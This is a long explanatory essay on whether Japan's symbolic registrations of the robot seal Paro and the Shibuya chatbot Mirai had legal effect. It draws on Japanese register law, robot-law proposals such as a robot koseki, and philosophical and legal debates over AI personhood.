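# Japan's Symbolic Registrations of Robots and AI: Meaningful or a Category Error?

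## What did Nanto and Shibuya register, and did it have legal effect?

Japanese municipalities keep a family register, or koseki, which lists Japanese nationals and their family ties, and a residence register, which lists who lives where. In 2010 Nanto, a city in Toyama Prefecture, reportedly gave a document modelled on the family register to Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby harp seal and used in hospitals and nursing homes. In November 2017 Shibuya Ward in central Tokyo gave a special residence certificate, modelled on an entry in the residence register, to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy.

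Some observers have taken such documents as early steps towards citizenship for robots, while others would call them a category error, meaning that they treat a thing as something it cannot be. How to read them depends largely on what they were. Mirai's certificate was commemorative and had no legal effect. Paro's case is less certain, because the story rests on one anthropologist's account and no city record has surfaced to confirm it, but Japanese law makes a genuine entry very unlikely.

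### The family register

The koseki took its national form soon after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new central government needed to know whom it could tax and conscript. *The Robot Koseki* (Jones, 2018) treats it as one half of Japanese family law. The Civil Code sets out relatives' obligations to one another, and the koseki lets others, such as a bank, a school or a prospective spouse, verify who the relatives are.

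Each register covers one family, either a married couple and the children who share their surname or a single parent and children. Nobody has to live at the registered address, and hundreds of people reportedly use Tokyo Disneyland or the Kōshien baseball stadium. Officials record births, deaths, marriages, divorces, adoptions, changes of name and gender, and the gain or loss of nationality. Only Japanese nationals have a register, and a foreign spouse appears as a note in the Japanese partner's. Krogness's *Jus koseki household registration and Japanese citizenship* cites the standard manual for koseki officials, which describes the system as a ledger of Japan's citizens because it should include every citizen and includes no non-citizens. Every citizen has had to register since the first Koseki Law of 1871.

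The legal effect of a register entry depends on the event. A birth entry proves something that has already happened. A child of a Japanese parent is generally Japanese by descent, and an extract from the register is the usual evidence of it. A marriage entry, however, creates the legal status. A couple may hold a wedding, live together and raise children, but they are legally unmarried until they file the form. Jones gives the example of an airliner that crashed in 1966 on its way from Osaka to Matsuyama, killing everyone on board, including twelve couples on their honeymoon. None of the couples had registered their marriage, so the spouses had no family relationship in law. Divorce by agreement also takes effect through registration, and in 2015 about 88% of Japanese divorces took effect through paperwork alone.

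A clerk cannot create a legal relationship just by writing it down. Registration completes a marriage because the Civil Code provides for marriage and makes registration the final step. Jones explains that only relationships the Code provides for can appear in the koseki, and that officials reject filings that do not conform. They will not accept a marriage form from someone whose register shows an existing spouse, which makes bigamy almost impossible to commit. They also enforce small requirements. In 2013 the Supreme Court sided with an office that had rejected a birth report because the parents refused to tick the box stating whether the child was born in or out of wedlock.

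A city would need more than its mayor's approval to enter a robot in the koseki, or family register. Article 1 of Japanese Law Translation's *Family Register Act* (1947) puts the mayor in charge of the work but classes it as a "statutory entrusted function", a national government task that municipalities carry out on its behalf. The Ministry of Justice supervises this work. Under the current Act, in Japanese Law Translation's newer version, the responsible bureau director may question people who file notifications and ask them for documents in order to advise or instruct the mayor.

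### The residence register and its commemorative copies

The residence register records who lives in each municipality, including special wards such as Shibuya. The purpose clause of its governing statute, as translated by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls for this record to be accurate and consistent. Nippon Foundation's *The Machinery of the Basic Resident Registration System* lists proof of address and compiling the voters list among the register's main uses. People ask for an extract, the jūminhyō or residence certificate, when they enrol a child in school or apply for local services.

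Since 2012 the residence register has included foreigners, so an entry has no bearing on nationality. According to Inagi City's *The system regarding foreign residents has changed*, guidance from a municipality in western Tokyo, this covers only foreigners who live in Japan legally for more than three months and have an address. The register affects daily life a good deal, and Jones notes that lawmakers now tie more regulation to it and less to the koseki.

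Municipalities also have a custom of issuing imitation certificates. A special residence certificate (tokubetsu jūminhyō) looks like the real extract, with a name, a birth date and an address, but is issued to a cartoon character, an animal, a statue or a snowman. Niiza, a city in Saitama Prefecture, made Astro Boy a special resident in 2003, the year of the robot's birth in Osamu Tezuka's comics. Yokohama's Nishi Ward honoured the wild seal Tama-chan at about the same time, and in 2004 Kasukabe did the same for the family in the cartoon *Crayon Shin-chan*, which is set there. The certificates serve as souvenirs and publicity, and do not enter the recipients in the register or give them any claim on the city. By the time of Paro's reported koseki, a Japanese city had therefore already "registered" a fictional robot, and few people thought this had changed the law of persons.

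A municipal document without statutory force can still have practical consequences if other people choose to honour it. Shibuya began issuing certificates to same-sex couples in 2015, and other municipalities followed. Jones calls the certificates' value largely symbolic because they create no marriage and no entry in the koseki. But Sapporo's certificates, introduced in 2017, helped partners receive life insurance money and use family discounts on mobile phones. These benefits were possible because the partners are people who can own an insurance policy and sign a phone contract, which a cartoon character cannot do.

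### Who counts as a person in Japanese law

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties. Japan's Civil Code recognises natural persons and juridical persons as holders. Natural persons are human beings, who have private rights from birth under Article 3. Under Article 33, juridical persons, such as companies and foundations, exist only where the Code or another statute provides for them. Parliament has passed no such statute for robots or software.

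The Code has a separate category for things, which Article 85 defines as tangible objects. Paro is a thing in this sense, and people buy, own and resell it like any other appliance. A chatbot is intangible, so it is not even a thing under the Code. It is legally a service that companies run on their computers, governed mostly by contract and copyright law.

The registers record existing legal persons and do not create them. A child has rights from birth, before the birth is registered, and a company can hold property and sue without ever having a koseki. If a clerk entered a robot by mistake or as a favour, the robot would not become a person. The entry would be an error, and Articles 113 to 117 of the Family Register Act set out how to correct errors, including entries that the law does not permit.

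### Paro's family register

Takanori Shibata, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, created Paro. *PARO for Emotional Support* (2019), a product page from the Japanese space agency JAXA, lists the business's headquarters in Nanto and describes Paro's two markets as companionship at home and therapy in places such as hospitals, hospices and schools.

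The account of the koseki comes from Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist of Japan at the University of Michigan, who told it at a conference in Anchorage in February 2016. According to McCoy (2016), in *Research*, the government granted Paro a koseki in 2010, declared Shibata the legal father and gave the date of birth as 7 November 2010. Robertson argued that having a Japanese father entitled Paro to a koseki, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship".

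Shibata was the other keynote speaker at the same conference, and McCoy mentions no objection from him, which is weak evidence that some document existed. It is unclear what kind of document it was, because McCoy writes only of "the government" and names neither a city nor a ministry. Nanto is a natural candidate, since municipalities run the koseki and Paro's maker has its headquarters there. The date is also odd. By McCoy's own account, the US Food and Drug Administration certified Paro as a medical device in 2009, a year before its official birth. And 7 November 2010 was a Sunday, which would suit a ceremony better than office business, though a birth date can fall on any day.

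The larger difficulties are legal. A newborn is normally added to a parent's existing register rather than given its own. A child born outside marriage takes the mother's surname, but Paro has a father and apparently no mother. A birth report ordinarily comes with a certificate from the doctor or midwife who attended the birth. It is also unclear which Paro the register describes, because a koseki identifies one individual, with one date of birth and one set of parents, and its maker produces many Paros.

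Robertson's reasoning also gets the order wrong, because a koseki entry records parentage that already exists. Shibata could be Paro's legal father only if Paro could already have a father under the Civil Code, and writing Shibata's name in the box does not give Paro that capacity. The same article wrongly reports that the foreign-born cannot become Japanese citizens. Japan does naturalise foreigners, and the error is a reason to be careful with the article's other legal details, whether the speaker or the reporter made it.

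No document from Nanto or Japanese news report from the time has come to light, so it is unclear whether the city produced a commemorative sheet in the style of a koseki or an official made a real entry that the law did not allow. A commemorative sheet seems far more likely, because Japanese towns had been making such souvenirs for years and a robot seal with a local manufacturer was an obvious recipient. For a real entry, the municipal office would have had to break the rules it normally applies without the Ministry of Justice noticing.

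### Shibuya Mirai's residence certificate

Shibuya's case is much better documented, because the companies involved wrote about their work. Dentsu, a large Japanese advertising agency, devised the chatbot as a central part of a campaign to tell residents about the ward's new long-term plan, the Shibuya Ward Basic Concept. Otaki describes how the partners divided the work in *"AI Character Chatbot" Becomes a Shibuya Resident!* Dentsu designed the character and led the writing, in close consultation with the ward. Microsoft built the software, using technology from Rinna, its earlier chatbot in the persona of a high-school girl. Transcosmos, an outsourcing company that had experience running chatbots, managed the risks.

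Users reached Mirai through LINE, a messaging app that most people in Japan have. A machine-learning model generated Mirai's small talk, while its replies to questions about the ward or its own life drew on answers the team had prepared. A second AI program checked the replies for anything inappropriate. The designers gave Mirai a family, a school and a hobby (photography), and made its face from photographs of children who lived in the ward or attended ward events. They chose a child partly because people forgive a child's mistakes more easily. Mirai also aged: AFP's *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017) described Mirai as a first-grader, and by the time of Otaki's article, about a year later, Mirai was in second grade.

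AFP dates the grant of residency to Saturday 4 November 2017. Shibuya said it wanted to make local government more familiar to residents and to let officials hear more of their opinions. The ward gave Mirai a special residence certificate, as both AFP's story and its caption to a picture of the document, released by the ward that day, call it. Astro Boy had received the same kind of certificate from Niiza, and neither of them was put on the residence register as a result. AFP's story was therefore wrong to say that the certificate made Mirai the first AI bot in Japan, and maybe in the world, with a place on "a real-life local registry".

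Microsoft and Dentsu give different reasons for the registration. Microsoft's *AI in Japan* says that the mayor, Ken Hasebe, conferred residency at a ceremony to reward the bot for serving the community so well. Otaki describes it as a publicity device that the team prepared in advance to attract attention at the announcement. Otaki's colleague Shinya Miura, who wrote part of the same article, adds that registration also made the character seem more real. Dentsu had a motive for stressing how carefully it planned, since the article is aimed at companies that might want a chatbot, but the dates support its account. After about six months of development and testing, the partners unveiled Mirai at a ward festival in November 2017 as an AI that was already a registered resident. Some people may have used a trial version before then, but the bot can have done little public service by the day of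 the launch.

Over the next eleven months, Mirai gained about 19,000 friends on LINE and held some 1.3 million conversations, or nearly seventy per friend. The ward has about 224,000 inhabitants, but anyone with the app could add Mirai, so many of the friends may have lived elsewhere. The ward had also hoped to learn what residents thought, which these figures don't measure. Otaki lists ways of gathering residents' opinions among the future plans, which suggests that this part of the project had not got far.

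### What genuine entries would have brought

Even if both documents had been real, Mirai would not have been a Japanese citizen, because the residence register covers both citizens and foreigners and does not confer nationality. It makes sense to talk about citizenship only for Paro, whose koseki would have been evidence of Japanese nationality.

To vote, a person must be a Japanese national, be at least eighteen and be on the voters list, which municipalities draw from the residence register. A real seven-year-old cannot vote, so Mirai would not have gained a vote. Paro's birth date is in November 2010, so it would turn eighteen in November 2028, but it would need a registered address as well as a koseki to be on the list.

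Taxes and benefits mostly follow residence. A municipality taxes its residents' income, so a child without income owes nothing. Legal residence would have made more difference to Mirai's benefits. A real first-grader in Shibuya has a place at a public school, health cover, and parents who can claim child allowance from the ward. Mirai attends an elementary school only in the profile that Dentsu wrote, and the special certificate did not entitle its fictional parents to the allowance.

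The koseki would have had its strangest effects within the family. The Civil Code requires parents and children to support each other, so Shibata would have had to support Paro, and Paro might one day have had to support Shibata. As a child, Paro would also be an heir, and Shibata's other heirs would need its agreement before they could divide the estate. When a child is too young to answer for its own acts, the Civil Code makes the people with a duty to supervise it liable instead. An injured person would look in the koseki to find the parents. But someone injured by a faulty Paro would turn to the manufacturer or the nursing home using it, as they would have done before 2010.

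## What do scholars of robot law make of registering machines?

Scholars of robot law mostly ask who should be responsible when a machine causes harm, and some think a register would help. Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, drew up an early set of principles for robots in Japan. Jones, who teaches law at Doshisha University in Kyoto, described the koseki to propose a similar register for robots. Shimpo seems never to have commented publicly on Paro or Mirai, and the conference draft of Jones's article mentions neither, so we can only infer how their ideas apply to the two cases.

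### Shimpo's eight principles

Shimpo presented eight principles of robot law in October 2015, at a meeting to prepare for a Japanese robot law society, and published them in *The General Overview of Robot Law by Interdisciplinary Legal Fields* (2017). Jones gives a rough English summary:

1. Humanity first: robots may not harm people or become people.
2. Obedience to order: robots must follow human orders and remain under control.
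3. Secrecy and privacy: robots must keep the information they gather confidential.
4. Use limitation: robots must keep to their intended use, and nobody may use them to harm humans.
5. Security safeguards.
6. Openness and transparency: people must be able to see how robots are designed and used.
7. Individual participation: people must take part in making the rules for robots, and robots must not govern people.
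8. Accountability: there must be rules on liability for the harm robots cause.

The model was a set of privacy principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1980. Shimpo explains in *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？* ("Do AI principles work?", 2019) that these principles had no legal force, yet countries around the world based their data protection laws on them. Shimpo thought good principles for robots could become law in the same way. The last five headings come almost unchanged from the OECD. The duties not to harm people and to obey them recall Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Shimpo regards as an idea, not law. The ban on becoming people has no counterpart in either source.

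It is also hard to interpret, because the wording is Jones's, while Shimpo's heading is only "Humanity First". It might mean that robots must not pass for human, or that the law must not give them the status of people. If it is about status, a genuine koseki entry for Paro would break it by counting a machine among Japan's citizens, but a souvenir would not. If it is about imitation, Mirai is the more awkward case, because the ward introduced it openly as an AI but the designers gave it a child's face and life story.

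Secrecy and accountability probably mattered more to the people who used Mirai. Some of their conversations with it were presumably private. Shimpo's principles would require rules on who may read those conversations and who is responsible for bad advice. The residence certificate did not settle either question.

### Tools and "AI persons"

In a November 2016 talk, published as *ロボットと人工知能の普及と法的課題* (2017) ("The spread of robots and AI and the legal issues"), Shimpo suggested that the law might one day recognise an "AI person" (AI-jin), by analogy with hōjin, the word for a juridical person such as a company. The argument starts from unemployment. An AI with rights would also have duties, so if a company replaced its staff with AI, the AI could pay the tax that goes with the work. This is a weak reason for personhood, because the state could tax the company instead.

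Shimpo presented the eight principles in the same talk and apparently saw no conflict, and there may be none. The Japanese heading of "Humanity First" refers to human beings (ningen), and a company is a legal person but not a human being. On this reading, a robot could become a legal person, as a company does, but could never count as a human being.

Paro's koseki would be the wrong document even for an AI person. Companies appear in a commercial register, which lists details such as their directors and head office, and an AI person modelled on a company would presumably need something similar.

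The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set a different condition in its 2017 ethical guidelines, which Shimpo reproduces. To become a member of society, or something like one, an AI must be able to follow the same guidelines as the organization's own members. Mirai became a "resident" on the day of its launch, and the ward does not seem to have set any such condition.

For now, *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law* (Shimpo, 2018) classes AI and robots as things, describing them as "nothing more than tools which only operate according to human intentions". That description was already a little too simple for Mirai. Its makers had a second program check its replies, presumably because nobody could know in advance what Mirai would write.

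Shimpo wants lawyers to re-examine the law before autonomous robots become common, mainly because of liability and security. If a robot has a defect, anyone it harms can claim against the manufacturer under product liability law. If an AI's own reasoning leads to a harmful decision, Shimpo thinks current law may not address the harm, because product liability does not cover information as such. Security failures also become more dangerous when software controls a machine that moves, since malware in a household robot or a self-driving car could injure someone as well as destroy files.

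Shimpo later turned to cybernetic avatars, which are robots or on-screen figures that a person operates remotely. *サイバネティック・アバターの存在証明* (Shimpo, 2021) ("Proof of existence for cybernetic avatars") announces the beginning of "avatar law". Registration is useful here because anyone who deals with an avatar may need to know who is operating it.

### Jones's Robot Koseki

Jones starts from the same liability problem but looks for an answer in family law. A robot acts as a single unit, although its manufacturer, programmer, owner and user may all have contributed to what it does. Children also move about unpredictably and sometimes hurt people, and the law has long had rules on when their parents must pay. Under an influential summary of American tort law, for example, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they are able to and know, or should know, that they need to. Jones therefore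 suggests treating robots as "perpetual children", for whom an adult is always responsible. A rule like the one for parents could work for robots if courts knew who the "parents" were.

The register would define what a robot is, which scholars dispute. Some require a physical body or a human likeness, while others include pure software. Jones would avoid the dispute by counting any machine on the register as a Robot, with a capital R. Two identical machines could then differ in law because only one was registered. Registration would bring advantages. Whoever answers for a Robot might have to pay for an accident only if they had been careless (negligence), while for an unregistered machine they would have to pay regardless (strict liability). The state might also tax Robots differently, or give the recordings in a home Robot stronger protection against searches.

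A machine would have to meet technical conditions to be registered. Jones's list includes limits on size and speed, location tracking, protection against malware, encryption of recordings, regular software updates, a remote shutdown switch, and a "black box" that records what happens inside the robot. In the 2019 published version, which Schröder quotes in *Robots and Rights* (2021), the black box also logs what the robot has learned. The system would automatically reject a machine that did not qualify, much as a koseki office rejects a form that breaks the rules.

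The entry would also name the robot's maker, programmer and owner and, if the robot was rented out, its user. Legislators, courts and the parties could then attach rules to these roles, such as who pays for damage, who keeps what the robot earns and who controls its data. Jones hesitates over whether companies should be allowed to fill these roles, because people often use companies to limit their liability, but settles for "a responsible human (or at least a corporation)".

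None of this would make the robot a person. A robot in Jones's register would be a dependant, whereas Robertson took Paro's koseki as a sign that robots have a route to citizenship. To reach a kind of adulthood, the robot would have to leave the register or move to a higher one for sentient robots, which Jones regards as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

Jones also warns repeatedly that the article does not praise the koseki as a way of regulating human families. The koseki once recorded births outside marriage, outcaste ancestry and criminal convictions, and for decades members of the public could pay to look up other people's families. But Jones wants some of the same features for robots. Jones thinks the law should discriminate against unregistered machines, and strangers should be able to look up a robot before they deal with it. A robot has no privacy to lose, but its owner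 and user do, so Jones would restrict access to their personal information.

Others have proposed robot registers without reference to Japan. The European Parliament recommended one for advanced robots in 2017. As Schröder reports, a group convened by a British research council had already suggested a register like the one for cars, so that an injured person could at least find out who was responsible for the robot. Members of the group also insisted that robots are simply not people, and they evidently saw no contradiction between that view and registering robots.

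### A wallet in a shopping mall

Jones illustrates the proposal with a security robot that picks up a dropped wallet in a shopping mall. As the robot heads for the mall office, a passer-by grabs the wallet and walks away. The passer-by's crime, if any, depends on who possessed the wallet while the robot was carrying it. Jones mentions the owners of the mall, the robot and the wallet as candidates and leaves the question open.

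The answer could make a large difference in Japan. Under the Penal Code, taking something from another person's possession is theft and carries up to ten years in prison, while keeping lost property that nobody possesses carries at most one year. The robot cannot legally possess the wallet because it is not a person.

Suppose a management company owns the robot and rents it to the mall. A court would learn from Jones's register which machine was involved, that the company owned it and the mall used it, and who had made and programmed it. The black box might show when the robot picked up the wallet and where it was going. The court would still need a rule, for instance that a robot's registered user possesses whatever it picks up. Under that rule, the mall possessed the wallet and the passer-by is a thief. Otherwise the judges would have to work from the rental contract and the general law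 of possession, which they could probably do without a register, since the mall would be unlikely to deny using the robot. The register would help more if a robot with no obvious owner had picked up the wallet in the street.

Paro's document would be much less useful. According to Robertson's fuller account, quoted by Schröder, the mayor of Nanto granted it on 7 November 2010, and it gives a birth date of 17 September 2004. The report of the Anchorage conference seems to have confused the two dates. By the birth date, Paro would have turned eighteen in 2022, not 2028. The document covers one particular Paro. Robertson calls it a "special family registry", which sounds much like a special residence certificate and makes a genuine entry even less likely.

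If this Paro were holding the wallet, a court could learn from the document who invented the robot, but not who owned it, which nursing home was using it or who was responsible for its software. Even a genuine koseki would lead the court to the wrong person, because parents manage a young child's property and Shibata might never have visited the nursing home. His authority is itself doubtful, because the Civil Code by default gives parental authority over a child born outside marriage to the mother, and Paro apparently has no mother. The entry fits better with the fictional robot law in Tezuka's Astro Boy comics. Jones summarises that law in a footnote, including its rule that a robot must call the human who made it "father".

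Mirai has no body, but Jones would allow a category for mostly virtual robots. An entry for Mirai might have been quite informative. Three companies and the ward shared the work, so someone who missed a deadline because Mirai gave a wrong answer might not know which of them to complain to. A residence certificate has no space to name a manufacturer because it is designed for human residents.

### Problems with the register

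It may be hard to say who programmed a robot, because the software may be open source, with hundreds of contributors, or the robot may be an empty shell that an AI controls over a network. Jones replies that the register need only name the "gatekeeper" who allowed the code to run, not its author. By default this could be the manufacturer. If the owner or someone else changed the software, that person would have to prove that they were not to blame. But the technical conditions for registration may also require robots to accept regular updates. An owner who installs a required update should not become responsible for what is in it, so the rule would need an exception.

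Entries can also go out of date. The human koseki may show a couple as married long after they have separated, and a robot may change hands several times. Jones would keep the registered owner liable until someone files the change, which gives sellers a strong reason to file. This could be harsh on an owner whose robot has been stolen or hacked, so evidence of the theft or hack would shift the burden of proof. That seems workable for thefts, which people usually notice. But few owners could show that their robot had been hacked, and they would depend heavily on the black box.

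Jones's reply on industry capture is less convincing. Jones thinks that manufacturers and standards bodies could set up the register without waiting for governments, as engineers did with many internet standards. But manufacturers would benefit from a register that hides who is liable. Jones sees this danger and wants some government involvement, or perhaps active judges, to counter it, but doesn't say how much. Governments could apply some pressure by refusing to buy unregistered robots. Yet if companies can fill the roles on the register, a manufacturer could still list a subsidiary with no money as the owner. Compulsory insurance would help, but Jones leaves open whether to require it. Jones also has a personal stake in the idea, having applied for a patent on a robot registry system.

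Some manufacturers would no doubt complain that all this slows innovation. Jones answers that the people robots injure are seldom the ones innovating, and sees no reason why those injured should bear the losses.

### AI in current Japanese law

Japanese law has no koseki for robots and does not recognize AI systems as legal persons. The AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's first general statute on AI, treats AI as a technology to develop and use. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and gives responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions, businesses and the public, but it gives AI systems no rights or duties. In 2019, Shimpo had outlined a roughly similar law, a basic act on emerging technologies with headings for research, education, safety and fair access but none for legal personhood.

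Mirai is a fictional character as well as a chatbot, but characters have no better legal status than chatbots. Harata (2019), in *キャラクターの「人権」* ("The 'human rights' of characters"), notes that Japanese legal scholars have treated characters as objects, not as holders of rights. Harata thinks this could change in principle, because the legal definition of a human being is partly a fiction, but does not propose giving characters human rights now.

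Nagashima (2021), in *ロボットの保護・利用に関する法・倫理・政策* ("Law, ethics and policy on the protection and use of robots"), uses animal law as a model. Only humans are subjects of the law, but the law sorts animals into categories and sets out how people should treat each of them. Nagashima thinks this has helped people accept animals as members of society, and that similar rules could do the same for conversational robots, with different treatment during research, testing and everyday use. Japan's rabies law already requires owners to register their dogs with the municipality and make them wear its tag. If a dog bites someone, the city can find the owner, which is roughly what Jones wants a register to do for robots.

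## Is registering a machine a category error?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and used it in 1949 to attack the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is. The visitor mistakes the University for another building, when it is the way all of these are organised.

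Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* works from examples such as "the number two is blue", which seems wrong in a different way from a plain falsehood such as 2 + 2 = 5. Assumptions also matter, since "the priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to someone who assumes that all priests are men, but not to someone whose church has women priests. So "Paro is a citizen" is not necessarily a category mistake just because it sounds silly.

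Registering something is also an act, and acts can fail. In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin studied utterances that do something, such as naming a ship or making a bet. These work only if there is an accepted procedure and the people and circumstances suit it. Otherwise the act misfires, and nothing has been named or bet. One of Austin's examples is the saint who baptises penguins in Anatole France's novel *Penguin Island*. The baptism may be void because the procedure does not suit penguins, or because there is no procedure for baptising anything except humans. Austin thinks it makes no difference in theory which explanation we choose.

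Ryle and Austin both died long before anyone registered Paro or Mirai, so applying their ideas to the two documents is an extension that neither proposed.

### What a registration might assert

Someone who registers a machine might be claiming that it has a legal status, that it is the kind of being that can be a person, or only that the town is fond of it. The strength of the category error objection depends on which claim they are making.

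If the claim is about legal status, it is false in Japan but not a category error. Legal status depends on the law, which already grants it to companies. "Paro is a legal person" is false in the same way that "this couple is married" is false of a couple who never filed the marriage form.

The details on the documents are harder to defend. A koseki records births and parents, but Paro was made in a workshop. A residence certificate records where someone lives, but Mirai does not live anywhere. Entering such details for a machine comes closer to Ryle's kind of mistake, although the law can avoid even this problem by stipulation. A company doesn't live anywhere either, so Japanese law treats its head office as its address.

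In Austin's terms, a genuine koseki entry for Paro would have misfired, because the procedure exists but does not apply to robots, just as baptism does not apply to penguins. The mayor would also have lacked the power to make the entry, like the passer-by in another of Austin's examples who names a new ship without the authority to do so. Mirai's certificate did not misfire, because the ward correctly followed the custom of issuing souvenir certificates.

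The charge of category error is strongest when someone takes a registration to mean that the machine is a person in the way a child is. Even then, it may be simpler to call the claim false. If persons must be able to feel or to understand what they are doing, Paro is not a person, because it can do neither. Calling it a person would be a category error only if no machine could ever do these things, and philosophers disagree about whether any could.

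Mirai fits Ryle's example better than Paro does. Suppose a visitor to Shibuya sees the language model, the prepared answers, the program that checks the replies and the face made from children's photographs, and then asks to meet the seven-year-old boy. There is no boy apart from these things. Anyone who counted Mirai as another inhabitant of the ward would make the same mistake as the visitor to Oxford.

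A registration that expresses only affection is not a category error, because its claim is about the town rather than the machine. It could still be insincere. Austin calls such cases abuses, in which the act succeeds but is hollow, as when someone makes a promise without meaning to keep it. Dentsu planned Mirai's registration as publicity, which is a reason to doubt how much affection was behind it, though a town can be fond of a mascot and still use it in advertising.

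### The case against AI persons

The best-known critics of AI personhood mostly don't call it a category error. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted in a 2017 article that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. They regard legal personality as a useful fiction, and the law can give an entity some of its rights and duties while withholding others. They oppose granting it to machines because of how it would affect everyone else. The article appeared shortly before Mirai's launch and mentions neither Mirai nor Paro.

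Their main worry is that people would use machines as shields from liability. Suppose a company gives its most dangerous work to a robot that is legally a person, and the robot injures someone. The victim would have to sue the robot, which owns only what the company chose to give it. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, but they seldom do, and they may find no rule that lets them do the same with a new kind of legal person.

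Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to manage the price of tin. The Council borrowed heavily, and when the price collapsed in 1985, it could not pay its creditors. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the creditors could not recover the debts from the member states either. The Council at least had member states directing it, whereas an autonomous robot might have nobody directing it, and an apology or a prison sentence would mean nothing to it.

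Compulsory insurance could pay the victims, but a state that can require a robot to carry insurance can require its owner to carry it instead. The argument therefore supports compulsory insurance more strongly than it supports legal personhood for robots.

Neither Japanese document could have worked as a shield, because neither transferred any duty to the machine.

Bryson and the two lawyers were responding to the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against the idea. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed it and quoted their view that such a status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By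 June it had 257 signatures, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), in which one of the signatories explains why they signed.

Nevejans argued that none of the existing models of personhood would suit a robot. If the model were a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, including a right to citizenship, according to a passage that Gizmodo quotes. If the model were a company, people would have to represent and direct the robot. A trust would also need a human manager.

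The letter does not mention Paro or Mirai, but the objection about human rights applies most directly to a koseki, which is a register of citizens. The objection about companies is weaker because every robot on sale today has a manufacturer and an owner who could represent it.

The signatory writing on RENFORCE Blog comes closer to a category argument, saying that responsibility and damage are tied to human values, feelings and pain, so it is unclear what it would mean for a robot to be responsible. This is a good objection to blaming robots but a weaker one to making them pay damages, since companies regularly do so without feeling anything.

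The critics largely won in Europe. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU instead revised its product liability rules to treat software as a product, so people injured by it can claim compensation from its maker. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

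### Sophia and Diella

The closest comparison to the Japanese registrations is Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen. Mirai received its certificate ten days later, and the World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* called both pioneers in gaining statuses previously reserved for living beings. That was wrong about Mirai, because Astro Boy had already held the same kind of certificate for fourteen years.

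Critics quickly pointed out that Sophia seemed better off than many Saudi women. Sophia appeared on stage without a headscarf or a male guardian, at a time when a Saudi woman needed a guardian's permission to marry or travel abroad. Bryson objected that the announcement might lead people to think of a citizen as something they could buy and switch off. Others complained that Hanson's demonstrations made the robot look far more intelligent than it was.

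These objections depend on the word "citizen". Saudi Arabia never made clear which rights or duties Sophia had acquired, so the gesture may have had no more practical effect than a souvenir certificate. But a national government used the name of a real and valuable status that many residents could not get. Shibuya, by contrast, used a kind of document that Japanese readers already associated with cartoon characters. Paro's case is closer to Sophia's, at least in Robertson's account, because a koseki implies nationality. Robertson's criticism concerns the foreigners who live in Japan without a koseki.

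Albania went further than Saudi Arabia in one respect by giving a chatbot a government post. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an assistant on the government's online services portal, as the minister for public procurement. A presidential decree gave Rama responsibility for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human still answered for its work. Diella resembles Mirai more than Sophia does, because Diella and Mirai are both characters that a government used as the face of a public service.

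### Companies, rivers and relationships

Bryson and the two lawyers concede that the law can make persons of things that are not human, and defenders of AI personhood start from there. Companies are legal persons, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been one since 2017. Being human has not always been enough for full personhood either. *Legal Personhood*, an introduction to the subject from Cambridge University Press, points out that slaves often lacked it.

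Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, made an early and careful version of the argument in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, which *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* dates to 1992. He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money on someone else's behalf. One objection was that an AI could not compensate anyone for money it lost, and Solum replied that it could be insured. Another was that it might lack the judgement to handle a situation its instructions did not cover. He then asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake, and thought the answer should depend on how such machines behaved and what people had learned about minds by then.

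Solum wrote too early to discuss Paro or Mirai, but neither is a promising candidate by these tests. Paro cannot manage money, and Mirai's makers did not trust it to answer questions about the ward without a script.

A machine might also acquire some of the powers of a legal person by controlling a company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US law on limited liability companies would let software run one with no human owners. Courts may not accept this, but if they did, the machine would gain more from an ordinary company registration than Mirai gained from its certificate, because it could own property and sign contracts through the company.

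The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers a different defence, based on moral standing. People usually decide whether something deserves moral consideration by asking whether it has the right property, such as consciousness. In 2010, Coeckelbergh pointed out that nobody has settled which property matters, that it is hard to be sure whether another being has it, and that the boundaries between kinds of beings are not sharp. On the relational view, moral standing comes instead from how people live with and respond to a being. His article came out before Nanto's mayor issued Paro's document and seven years before Mirai existed.

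Another philosopher, David Gunkel, builds on this in *Robot Rights* (2018). He borrows from Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when one person meets another's face and feels bound to respond, before knowing anything about what is inside. Gunkel extends this idea from humans to robots that people encounter in a similar way, and argues that these robots should have some basic moral rights. His argument is about social robots in general and does not depend on either Japanese registration.

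If the relational view is right, the fact that Paro is a machine doesn't by itself show that registering it was a category error. A nursing-home resident who strokes and talks to Paro every day has a relationship with it, and that relationship might give others a reason not to throw it away in front of her. But the koseki covers only one particular Paro in Nanto, which she has probably never met, so it makes no difference to how anyone should treat hers.

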